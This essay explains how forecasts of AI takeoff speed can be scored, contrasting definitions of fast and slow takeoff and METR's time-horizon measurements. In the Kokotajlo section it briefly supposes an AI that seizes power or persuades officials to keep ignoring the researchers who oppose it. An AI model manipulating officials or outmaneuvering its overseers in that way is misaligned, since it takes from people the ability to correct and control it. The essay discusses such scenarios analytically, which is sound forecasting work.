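# Scoring forecasts of AI takeoff speed when their terms are disputed

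## What is a takeoff forecast, and what does it take to score one?

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, or in which its effects on the world become transformative. A takeoff forecast predicts how long that period will last, how abruptly it will begin, or how much AI will have changed the world before it begins. People have made such forecasts for nearly twenty years, and they now disagree about whose forecasts recent progress supports.

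Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI about as capable as humans across most intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. *AI Takeoff*, a wiki entry on the online forum LessWrong, describes takeoff as the passage from some threshold, often human-level ability, to a superintelligence that could control the fate of civilization. Other writers place the start or the end elsewhere. The researcher Tom Davidson, for example, measures takeoff by the share of human jobs AI can do, weighted by economic value. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Davidson expects about three years between AI that can do 20% of jobs and AI that can do all of them, followed by significantly superhuman AI within another year.

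One common reason to expect a short takeoff is recursive self-improvement. An AI that is good at AI research builds an AI that is even better at it, and the gains compound. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, illustrated the idea with computer chips. Human engineers were doubling transistor density about every year and a half. A mind running a million times as fast as a human one would get through a year of thinking in 31 seconds, so if thinking speed were the only limit, the next doubling would take about 47 seconds. Alexander, who retells the argument in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), adds that at such speeds other inputs would become the bottleneck. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replies instead that before there is AI that is great at improving itself, there will be AI that is mediocre at it, and that AI will already have sped up progress.

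### Why the speed matters

If takeoff is gradual, people will see it coming. Researchers can test AIs that are slightly below human level and learn from what goes wrong, and governments have time to act. The AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French research center, likewise says that developers who discover a flaw in a safety method can fix it before AI becomes much more powerful. In a sudden takeoff there is little warning. Most people would still think transformative AI was decades away, and safety methods would have to work the first time, without trial and error on weaker systems.

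The speed of takeoff also affects who controls it. In Alexander's account, a sudden takeoff leaves whoever has the first such AI in complete control of the process, while a gradual one plays out through ordinary political and economic competition, with many chances to influence events but no one in control. Alexander concludes that the slower the takeoff people expect, the more they should work on shaping government and corporate policy, and the less on getting every technical detail right in advance. People choosing between those kinds of work therefore have a practical reason to ask which forecasters have done better so far.

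### The people and the occasions

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated AI takeoff speed in a long series of blog posts, now collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a rapid, local rise in one AI's ability over weeks or hours. Hanson thought the AI revolution would resemble the Industrial Revolution, with many inventions building on one another over decades and no single moment when it happened. Yudkowsky expected it to take between a few hours and a few years, depending, as Alexander puts it, on where one starts measuring.

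Ten years later, in *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued for gradual change, joining a long-running argument between people who expect a breakthrough within a small group and people who expect continuous acceleration. Christiano reasoned that, in technology, whoever can build something impressive today could probably have built a slightly worse version a little earlier, and that the slightly worse version is usually still useful. Somewhat weaker AI should therefore have changed the world greatly before the most powerful AI exists. Christiano also put this gradual-takeoff view in measurable form, predicting that world output will double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. At present a doubling takes about 25 years.

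The sudden-takeoff view, associated with Yudkowsky, is that AI's decisive rise will be abrupt and may come with little prior effect on the world. Yudkowsky compares AI to the atomic bomb, which had no slightly worse version that destroyed slightly smaller cities. In late 2021 he and Christiano debated the question in a series of written conversations, joined by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had forecast the arrival of transformative AI from comparisons with biological brains. The participants struggled to find near-term events on which their views implied different odds, though Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually made a bet about AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A person can hold either view without being certain of it. Alexander reports that Christiano still gave a sudden takeoff about a one in three chance.

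### Stating a claim

Scoring a forecast takes three steps. First, a forecaster states a claim and assigns it a probability. Later, someone rules on whether the claim came true, and forecasters call this ruling the resolution. Finally, a formula turns the probability and the resolution into a score.

Many public predictions fail at the first step because they use words instead of a numerical probability. Morgan (2006), in *Regulation under Uncertainty*, describes an exercise in which science advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency and others at a meeting assigned probabilities to "likely" and "not likely" for the claim that a substance causes cancer in humans. The lowest probability they would call "likely" varied by four orders of magnitude from person to person, and some people's range for "likely" overlapped with other people's range for "not likely".

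Vague words also make it easy for forecasters to avoid blame. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has spent decades running tournaments in which people compete to give accurate probabilities. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) note that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%, and that forecasters whose predictions look wrong tend to say either that the event almost happened or that it will happen eventually. A takeoff forecaster who has named no date can always use the second defense.

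### Resolving it

Even with a probability and a date, a forecast can't be scored if nobody can tell what event it refers to. Decision analysts check for this with the clairvoyance test, or clarity test, which Ronald Howard set out in *Decision Analysis* (1988). The test imagines a clairvoyant who knows the whole future, including every newspaper and instrument reading, but exercises no judgment. A question passes if the clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it means.

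Morgan gives the example of "the retail price of gasoline in 2008". The clairvoyant knows every gasoline price that year but still cannot answer, because the phrase doesn't specify the location, time of year, or octane. "AGI will exist by the end of 2025" has the same problem. The clairvoyant would need to know which tasks the AI must do and how reliably, which humans to compare it with, and whether a system that has been built but not released counts. Christiano's claim about world output is much better specified, but someone must still decide in advance how to measure output if AI has killed the people who measure it, as Yudkowsky fears.

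Tournament organizers use a more practical version of the test. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), an AI agent vets draft questions before anyone forecasts on them. It must consider whether ten people looking at the question and the source would broadly agree on the outcome, whether a cutoff is "50% or more" or "more than 50%", and whether a technicality could produce an answer that goes against the spirit of the question.

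However, Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, describes a tradeoff between rigor and relevance. Policymakers care about the stability of the eurozone, but the question that passes the clairvoyance test is about Spanish bond yields, from which they can learn only a little about the eurozone. Tetlock suggests asking clusters of small questions that each bear somewhat on the large one. Takeoff is an especially hard case because the answer to the large question may be of no use by the time it arrives. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, raise this problem for forecasts of catastrophe in general, where a rigorous answer to the most relevant questions may be decades away.

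### Computing a score

Once a question has resolved, the rest is arithmetic. The most common formula is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. If *p* is the stated probability, and *x* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, then

Brier score = (*p* − *x*)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a confident and completely wrong one scores 1, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Starting in 2011, Tetlock and colleagues competed under this score in a tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community, with more than 200 questions on topics from oil prices to naval clashes.

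The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters expect the best (lowest) score by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but reports *p*. The expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². Its derivative with respect to *p* is 2(*p* − *q*), so the expected score is lowest only when *p* equals *q*.

The incentive to be honest can be weak, though. At the 2015 class, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman remarked that an analyst who is 95% sure may do best to say 100%, since being certain and right makes a career. Under the Brier score, that analyst's expected penalty is 0.0475 for saying 95% and only slightly higher, 0.05, for saying 100%. Tetlock replied that some proper rules penalize a wrong forecast of 100% far more heavily.

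The logarithmic score is one such rule. It is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

Logarithmic score = log₂ *p* if the event happens, and log₂(1 − *p*) if it does not

Here higher is better, and the best possible score is 0. Someone who gives an event a 50% chance scores −1 whether or not it happens. Someone who gives it a 100% chance and is wrong scores minus infinity, and later correct forecasts cannot make up for that.

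Two forecasters can be compared by their likelihood ratio, which is the probability the first assigned to the actual outcome divided by the probability the second assigned to it. The base-2 logarithm of this ratio is the first forecaster's credit over the second in bits, and it equals the first's logarithmic score minus the second's. Each bit doubles the first forecaster's weight relative to the second's.

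Suppose Ana and Ben forecast whether the first official estimate of US economic growth in 2028 will exceed 5%. Ana gives it a 40% chance and Ben gives it 10%.

| Outcome | Ana's Brier score | Ben's Brier score | Likelihood ratio | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth exceeds 5% | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.40 / 0.10 = 4, for Ana | 2 bits to Ana |
| It does not | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 / 0.60 = 1.5, for Ben | 0.58 bits to Ben |

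If growth exceeds 5%, an onlooker who had trusted Ana and Ben equally should now give Ana four times Ben's weight, or 80% against 20%, even though Ana thought the event would probably not happen. If growth stays lower, Ben gains only a little, because Ana also thought that outcome more likely. Each expects to come out ahead by their own probabilities, Ana by about 0.45 bits and Ben by about 0.33. Credit from further questions adds up, as long as each new probability takes account of the answers already known.

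These bits score Ana's and Ben's forecasts, not necessarily any theory of takeoff they hold. Ben might believe in gradual takeoff but be pessimistic about the US economy. For the gradual-takeoff view to gain two bits on the sudden-takeoff view, it would have to make rapid growth in 2028 four times as probable as the sudden-takeoff view does. Tetlock and colleagues ask when a contest tests theories and when it tests theorists, and observe that theories stated in ordinary language leave a lot of room to argue over what counts as a fair test. Tetlock suggests asking for probabilities conditional on each view, meaning how likely the event is if that view is correct.

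### Where an ambiguous term does its damage

Suppose Ana and Ben instead assign their 40% and 10% to the claim that AGI will exist by the end of 2025. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* uses "AGI" as its example of an ambiguous term. In 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen concluded that OpenAI's model o3 was AGI. The essay *AGI is not a milestone* reports his conclusion and calls it not crazy, but argues that no particular capability threshold has special significance.

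If the person resolving the question sides with Cowen, Ana gains two bits. If that person requires an AI that can do most intellectual work as reliably as a human professional, and finds that o3 cannot, Ben gains 0.58 bits. The choice of ruling shifts the result by more than two and a half bits, even if everyone involved agrees about what o3 can do. The failure is therefore in resolving the question. The scoring formula works equally well with either ruling, and its output looks just as exact.

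The mistake comes from the wording of the claim, and a careful judge cannot always repair it afterward. Ana's 40% may have been for something like o3, and Ben's 10% for the human professional. If someone had asked them about each separately, both might have said 40% for the first and 10% for the second. In that case they never disagreed, the likelihood ratio on either question is 1, and the credit due is zero bits.

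## What do "fast" and "slow" takeoff mean, and can one history be both?

"Fast takeoff" and "slow takeoff" are ambiguous in the same way as "AGI". Some writers use them for the time between two levels of AI ability, and some for how far one AI gets ahead of the rest of the world. Others mean how abruptly the economy speeds up, or how closely AI progress follows its earlier trend. These often go together but don't have to, so one history can be fast by one definition and slow by another.

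### Time between two levels

The philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff by the clock. In Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, takeoff begins when an AI is roughly human-level and ends when its intelligence vastly exceeds that of all humanity combined. The research group AI Impacts gives his three speeds in *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020). A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one lasts months or years, and a fast one lasts minutes to days. (A takeoff of three weeks falls between two categories.)

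To start this clock, someone must say when AI became human-level. Tobias Baumann, in *A framework for thinking about AI timescales*, doubts that there will be such a moment. AI beat people at chess and Go while it still lacked common sense. If its abilities stay that uneven, an AI that matches people at every intellectual task will have only just caught up at its weakest ones and will already be far ahead at most others. "Human-level AI" would then mark the end of takeoff instead of the beginning.

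Baumann instead defines takeoff as the time it takes for the share of world economic activity attributable to autonomous AI systems to rise from, say, 10% to 90%. Baumann also suggests measuring time in units other than calendar years. In "economic time", each doubling of the world economy counts as about 20 years, so a takeoff during which the economy quadruples lasts 40 economic years, however few calendar years pass. "Political time" similarly adjusts for the pace of social change. Baumann finds it plausible that takeoff will be quite fast in calendar time but much slower in economic and political time.

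It is difficult to tell how much AI contributes. If many companies sell similar AI, competition may push prices so low that their revenue reflects little of that contribution. Davidson's 20%-to-100% measure, from a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, avoids this problem by counting the cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate, whether or not anyone uses it for them. A law against AI doctors would slow takeoff by Baumann's measure but not by Davidson's.

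### One AI or the whole economy

Yudkowsky's foom is local as well as rapid: a single AI ends up far more capable than anything else in the world.

In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky used a bond to explain why takeoff could be fast. An investor who spends the interest earns a total that grows linearly, as *y* = *mt*, but if the interest is reinvested, d*y*/d*t* = *my* and the total grows exponentially, as *e*^(*mt*). Human brains have stayed roughly the same while they improved technology. An AI that rewrites its own methods of thinking also gets better at making further improvements, which adds another layer of compounding. Yudkowsky argued that such a loop should either run out of improvements quickly or "go foom" (accelerate explosively), and that it would be an unlikely coincidence for returns to diminish at exactly the rate needed to keep it at a human pace.

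One reader of that post objected that *m* can take any value, so the equation doesn't distinguish fast from slow. This seems right about the equation, since an economy growing at 3% a year also grows exponentially. Yudkowsky answered a similar objection by saying that he couldn't predict the exact path. He claimed only that people would experience a narrow range of speeds as gradual, and that AI's speed would probably fall outside it.

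Hanson disagreed mainly with the local part. He thought it unlikely that one AI project, or even a small group of them, would outstrip everyone else's abilities. People therefore tend to call his view "slow takeoff", although he has argued that machine intelligence could make the world economy double in a matter of months. He had in mind whole brain emulation, in which computers run detailed copies of human brains. Doubling every few months is very fast by any economic standard, but it isn't a foom because the growth is spread across many projects.

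### Christiano's test

Christiano also looks at the economy, but focuses on how its rapid growth begins. He calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling. He predicts a slow takeoff.

If output grows by a constant fraction *g* each year, it doubles in *n* years when (1 + *g*)^*n* = 2, so

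*g* = 2^(1/*n*) − 1

For a four-year doubling, *g* is about 0.19, or 19% a year. Doubling every 25 years, roughly the present pace, takes growth of 2.8% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. Christiano adds that an eight-year doubling, at about 9% a year, should likewise come before a two-year doubling, at about 41%. So a slow takeoff in his sense includes several years of growth at more than six times today's rate.

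AI Impacts takes "before" to mean that the longer doubling must finish before the shorter one starts. If the two could overlap, almost every history would count as slow, because output at least doubles over any four-year period that contains a one-year doubling, unless it shrinks over the other three years.

AI Impacts also applied a scaled version of the test to history, checking whether the world economy has ever doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found two apparent cases, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and another, based on sparse records, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. By this standard, the Industrial Revolution was a slow takeoff, and a fast AI takeoff would be the first fast takeoff in about five thousand years.

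However, AI can improve gradually and still fail the test. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on LessWrong, points out that if AI's part of the economy starts very small and grows much faster than the rest, it barely affects total output until shortly before it dominates. A reply to the post, evidently by Christiano, calculates how fast AI output can grow before takeoff fails the test. If AI is a perfect substitute for human labor, total output is human output (1 unit) plus AI output. If AI output also triples every year, the first one-year doubling happens when it grows from 100% to 300% of human output, which takes the total from 2 units to 4. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was 1/81 of a unit and the total was about 1.01. AI alone therefore almost doubled the total over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling, so takeoff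 only just counts as slow.

If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling of total output starts when AI output is an eighth of human output. By then, AI has added only 12.5% to the total. Takeoff is therefore fast by Christiano's test, even though AI output followed a smooth exponential curve throughout.

In the same reply, Christiano raises his probability of a fast takeoff, by this test, from 30% to between 40% and 50%. Almost all of that probability is for histories close to the boundary. He gives less than 10% to the kind of abrupt leap that another participant had compared to teleportation. Someone who heard only the new total could easily conclude that he had moved toward Yudkowsky, although he had moved away from him on abrupt leaps.

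### Whether output is the right thing to measure

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued over this test in a written exchange. Yudkowsky was happy to predict that no four-year doubling would come before a one-year doubling, as long as an AI consuming the solar system over a few days counts as a one-year doubling. But he thought the test misdescribed his view. Christiano had written that in a fast takeoff, growth jumps from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky mainly expected growth to stay at around 5% until everyone suddenly dies, with no period of 3,000% growth.

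His reason was that a lack of permission limits growth more than a lack of technology does. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, and the rest of the delay is bureaucratic. Many places make it illegal to build houses, and AIs would face the same laws. On this view, merely very useful AI can't get past these barriers quickly enough to double the economy, and any AI that can is already powerful enough to end the world. Christiano replied that there is plenty to build, including factories, solar panels, robots, chips and mining equipment. He granted that some jurisdictions might refuse to allow it but thought it unlikely that the whole world would.

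They also looked for something they could observe earlier, and Christiano suggested a year in which world output grows by 10%. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic, but he agreed that 10% growth clearly due to AI would sound much more like Christiano's forecast coming true than his own, though it was still possible under his view.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the corresponding author of AI Impacts' historical check, has since argued against using output to define takeoff. He says the point of no return is what matters, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Output rises only after companies have designed new products, built factories and displaced older firms. Gaining political or military control might take different abilities and less time. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace ordinary workers but could still be worth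 its price to a political faction. The AI might not even need to seize power if its only opponents are a small group of researchers, because persuading officials to keep ignoring them could be enough.

Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world output appeared to be on the same trend as in antiquity, and growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. A reader replied that growth was already speeding up by 1700. World population had grown by about 0.09% a year between 1000 and 1500, and by 0.18% a year over the next two centuries. Kokotajlo accepted that the example supported him less than he had thought. But his argument about delays doesn't depend on it, and I would be surprised if anyone could show that the two delays must be equal.

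The opposite mismatch is also possible. Kokotajlo imagines a government that requisitions computing centers and trains a human-level AI costing $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI quickly outmaneuvers its opponents, but for years it is too expensive to transform the economy. World output then doubles in four years before it doubles in one, so takeoff is slow by Christiano's test, even though nobody had much warning.

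Kokotajlo would instead call takeoff slower the more of these conditions hold before the point of no return: there have been smaller failures to learn from, the AIs are varied, many people are worried, no project is far ahead, and the world is already visibly strange. He admits that this definition has no precise resolution criteria, but he would rather sharpen a definition of what people care about than settle for an exact definition of something else. Tetlock described this tradeoff between rigor and relevance. Christiano favors output because he thinks it is a good indicator of other large effects, including military ones.

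Output is not a very rigorous measure either. Suppose statisticians measure it with a fixed basket of goods, and AI can lower the cost of only the half it can make. If that half becomes 10 times cheaper, the same money buys 1.8 times as many baskets, but even if it becomes 10,000 times cheaper, the same money buys only about twice as many. The reply to *A slow takeoff might still look fast* likewise predicts that takeoff will probably be fast under some measures of output and slow under others, depending mostly on the value assigned to AI's own research.

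### Physical technology, and no takeoff at all

In 2026 Cotra proposed measuring takeoff by the speed of progress in physical technology, which is closer to what people would see around them. Cotra supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. The measure is how many years of progress, at the average pace of the last 20 years, each calendar year would then bring in those fields.

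On the view Cotra calls fast, AI improves itself to a vastly superhuman level within months, while physical technology hardly changes. The AI then produces inventions that would have taken people centuries in months, weeks or even days. On the view Cotra calls slow, AI must also automate the physical work of making chips and everything else it runs on, so the change is more gradual and people see signs of it earlier. The world still becomes unrecognizable within years, a pace Bostrom would call moderate. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) uses a prediction of this kind by Cotra as its example of a claim that needs harder thought about what it would take to build such inventions.

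Cotra suspects that many people who expect AGI soon but aren't very worried expect no takeoff, and think AI will make research modestly faster or just keep it from slowing down. An economic version of this view is that world growth never reaches a very high level, perhaps 30% in a year. Superintelligence could exist in such a world. Christiano's two labels don't cover this case well, because the one-year doubling that separates them never happens.

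### Smooth progress and the word "slow"

Under another definition, a takeoff is continuous if AI ability develops roughly as one would have expected by extrapolating from past progress, regardless of duration or output. Some people prefer "gradual" or "incremental", because a mathematically continuous curve can still be almost vertical. Whether a takeoff counts as continuous also depends on which period one extrapolates from. Technology advanced much faster in the nineteenth century than in the eighteenth, so a careful extrapolation made in 1800 would have been badly wrong. Whether AI ability has in fact risen smoothly is a separate question that depends on how one measures a jump.

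Yudkowsky cautions that smooth causes can have abrupt effects. The reaction in a nuclear pile dies out if each neutron leads on average to fewer than one further neutron, and grows if it leads to more than one, so a tiny increase from 0.999 to 1.001 is enough to make it grow. He argues that people can always find something continuous in the history of an invention, whatever it did to the world.

Christiano's "slow takeoff" is close to continuous takeoff, and Raymond Arnold, a writer on LessWrong, thinks it is a bad name. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, Arnold says he long assumed that a slow takeoff meant one that took more calendar time. But if progress is smooth, useful AI helps develop better AI from early on, so superintelligence may well arrive sooner than if nobody applies AI to AI research until near the end. Arnold expects policymakers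 to hear "slow" and conclude that they have longer to prepare. He proposed "smooth" and "sharp", and would also accept "soft" and "hard".

*Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* makes a similar point with a graph on which the "slow" curve is above the "fast" one until they meet. But this assumes that both curves reach superintelligence on the same date. Yudkowsky objects that the date depends on how AI works. In his version of the graph, the slow curve starts to rise only a little before the fast one peaks, and reaches the top later. If he is right, "slow" does mean "later", and Arnold's complaint is somewhat weaker.

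Others defended the old terms, arguing that speed and arrival time are different. Someone who flies from Los Angeles to New York on Friday arrives after someone who set out by car on Monday, but nobody would say that flying is slower. On this view, "fast" describes how steep the curve is, and "timelines" already covers how soon takeoff comes. One defender conceded that in conversations about how soon AI will arrive, listeners will probably hear "fast" as "soon".

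A reply to Arnold's post noted that "smooth" still sounds as if ordinary people would have time to keep up. Another described a takeoff that is smooth but short. If the first transformative AI takes 3 × 10³³ computing operations to train and superintelligence takes 10³⁴, developers could cover that gap in about a year just by building bigger systems, with no jump. A third person pointed out that "slow" means more than ten years to one speaker and more than six months to another, and recommended naming a start, an end and a number. For scoring forecasts, that advice is better than any of the proposed pairs of words.

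### One history under each definition

In an invented history, world output grows by 4% in each of the first three years, 12% in the fourth, and 100% in the fifth. AGI arrives halfway through the third year, and superintelligence 18 months later, at the end of the fourth. AI ability rises smoothly throughout, and several firms stay close together.

Output rose by 26% over the first four years (1.04 × 1.04 × 1.04 × 1.12 ≈ 1.26), far short of the doubling required by Christiano's test. Passing would have required growth of about 78% in the fourth year.

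To apply Baumann's measure, we must also assume that everything other than AI keeps growing at 4% a year and that total output keeps doubling annually after the fifth year. AI's share then passes 10% early in the fifth year and reaches 90% about 3.4 years later. The economy doubles 3.4 times in that period, which is about 67 years of economic time.

| Definition | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
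| Bostrom: human level to superintelligence | 18 months | Moderate |
| Yudkowsky: foom | Took over a year, and no AI got far ahead | No foom |
| Hanson: economy-wide growth | Rapid growth, shared among several firms | Close to Hanson's picture |
| Christiano: four-year doubling first | Only 26% growth in the four years before | Fast |
| Continuous takeoff | Ability stayed on trend | Continuous; "smooth" in Arnold's terms |
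| Baumann: 10% to 90% of the economy | 3.4 calendar years, or 67 economic years | Fast by the calendar, slow in economic time |
| Cotra: progress in physical technology | Not stated | Undecided |
| No takeoff | Growth reached 100% in a year | False |

People in this world could agree on every fact and still disagree about who was right. Suppose Ben had given "slow takeoff" a 70% chance. A judge who takes the term to mean smooth progress gives him a logarithmic score of −0.51, and a judge who applies Christiano's test gives him −1.74.

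Even the two economic measures that Christiano proposed give conflicting results. At the end of the fourth year, output has just grown by 12%, and if AI is clearly the cause, Yudkowsky has already agreed that this looks more like Christiano's forecast than his own. A year later, the first one-year doubling is complete and no four-year doubling came before it, so Christiano's prediction of a slow takeoff is wrong by his own test.

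## Has AI ability risen smoothly or in jumps?

To check whether AI progress has been continuous, someone has to choose a measure of ability, extend its past trend, and decide how far above the trend a new result must be to count as a jump.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives a procedure for measuring discontinuities in technology in general. The method is to calculate how many years a metric would have taken to rise from its last known value to its new one at its previous average rate, then subtract the years that actually passed. Suppose a metric was at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by 2 units a year, and is now at 800. The 200-unit rise would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

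If the metric had been growing exponentially, the formula becomes

discontinuity = doubling time × log₂(new value / old value) − time elapsed

AI Impacts measures a discontinuity in years of progress at the previous rate, and calls it substantial at ten years and large at a hundred. It calls a discontinuity "robust" if it clearly departs from an established trend, since a new point that misses a noisy or sparse trend is less surprising. Faster growth is not in itself a discontinuity. After one jump the researchers keep using the old trend, but after two in a row they start a new, steeper one. They looked at 37 technological trends and found ten events that were both large and robust, though they had deliberately looked for abrupt cases.

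### METR's time horizons

The best-known long-run measure of AI ability is the time horizon, which is how long a task takes skilled humans when a model has a 50% chance of completing it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task, and the time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

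A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The AI's even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and its chance on any one task can be very different. GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human testers started each task without background, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers instead of people who already know the project.

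In its 2025 paper, METR found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that the best models had reached about an hour. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Time horizons grow a little over threefold a year at the earlier rate and tenfold at the later one.

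### The size of one jump

In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 surprised even people who followed these figures closely. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts its time horizon at about 12 hours, up from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released two and a half months earlier. The increase is log₂(12/5), or about 1.26 doublings.

To express this in AI Impacts' terms, we need the earlier doubling time, which depends on where the trend starts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three figures.

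| Start of trend | Doubling time | Progress the step was worth | Distance ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 8.1 months | 5.6 months |
| 2023 | 131 days | 5.4 months | 2.9 months |
| 2024 | 89 days | 3.7 months | 1.2 months |

On any of these trends, the step is a small fraction of the ten years that AI Impacts requires. But a metric that grows this quickly could almost never meet that requirement. To meet it on the longest trend, Opus 4.6 would have needed a time horizon about 500,000 times that of Opus 4.5, or more than a thousand years of full-time human work. Even a jump from five hours to a month of work, which would astonish people in the field, would be a discontinuity of only about two and a half years. Jumps of months or a few years also matter for AI.

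The shape of the trend matters even more than its starting date. A straight line from almost zero in early 2019 to 5 hours in late 2025 rises by about 0.74 hours a year. At that rate, the extra 7 hours are equal to nine and a half years of progress, and the discontinuity is about nine years. METR found that an exponential curve fits the data much better, which is a good reason not to use a straight line. Still, the choice between the two changes the discontinuity for the same pair of models from about nine years to a few months.

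The measurements are also uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. At 5 hours, there was no progress and the model was two and a half months behind the trend. At 66 hours, it was about 21 months ahead. Such intervals are wide partly because there are too few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the models of its time, so one or two extra successes could noticeably raise a model's time horizon.

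### When the tasks change

METR has to keep adding longer tasks as models improve, and each change affects the results. In January 2026 it expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and retested 14 models. Its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, though the models were the same. METR had also retested fewer models than it originally tested and switched to different testing software, which made a small difference. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two sets measure slightly different things.

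The November 2026 figures come from another new set of tasks, which includes much longer and more open-ended ones. METR had warned that its previous set was unreliable above 16 hours, so it needed a change to keep measuring the best models. Because the tasks changed, November's 27 hours can't be compared directly with February's 12 hours. Going from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 takes 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. That is slower than the doubling every 3.6 months in METR's report, but the tasks differ at each end, so we can't tell from these two points which rate is closer to the truth.

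It is also unclear whether 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is an acceleration. It is much faster than the long-run figure of 196 days but slower than the 89 days that METR reported in January for the period since 2024, so it could fairly be called either a speed-up or a slowdown.

The doubling time is robust to errors in METR's human times, which are a common worry. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis under various assumptions about those times. The time horizons changed by a factor of up to 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10%. One would expect this if the errors are proportionally similar for short and long tasks. Doubling every task's human time, for example, would double every model's time horizon without changing the doubling time. But the doubling time could be wrong if the proportional error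 grows with task length. This might happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest testers, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

### One bend or a gradual acceleration

If AI gradually speeds up research, as Christiano expects, the doubling time of AI ability should keep getting shorter. A single important invention would instead cause one abrupt change in the growth rate, with steady growth before and after.

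METR's doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days could reflect either gradual acceleration or a single speed-up in 2024. The three periods overlap, and each later start leaves out more of the slow early years, so the doubling time would fall in either case.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests the two possibilities more directly by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and checking how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics tests, and Epoch's general index of benchmark scores. Across those three, the best predictions came from fitting one trend to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and another to all other models. The reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

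This looks more like a sudden speed-up than a gradual one. However, several smoothly accelerating curves also did well on each individual measure, and Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. The fourth measure, a test in which models get five attempts to write working code without outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch had only about a year of data on this test from before reasoning models, so it might have missed an acceleration.

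If the bend is real, it supports neither side very strongly. People developed reasoning models, so the speed-up mostly didn't come from the feedback from AI to AI research that Christiano had in mind. It was also far smaller than a foom, since progress became only two or three times as fast.

A second speed-up may have begun in late 2025. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic's version of the Epoch index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, which would fit Christiano's account better.

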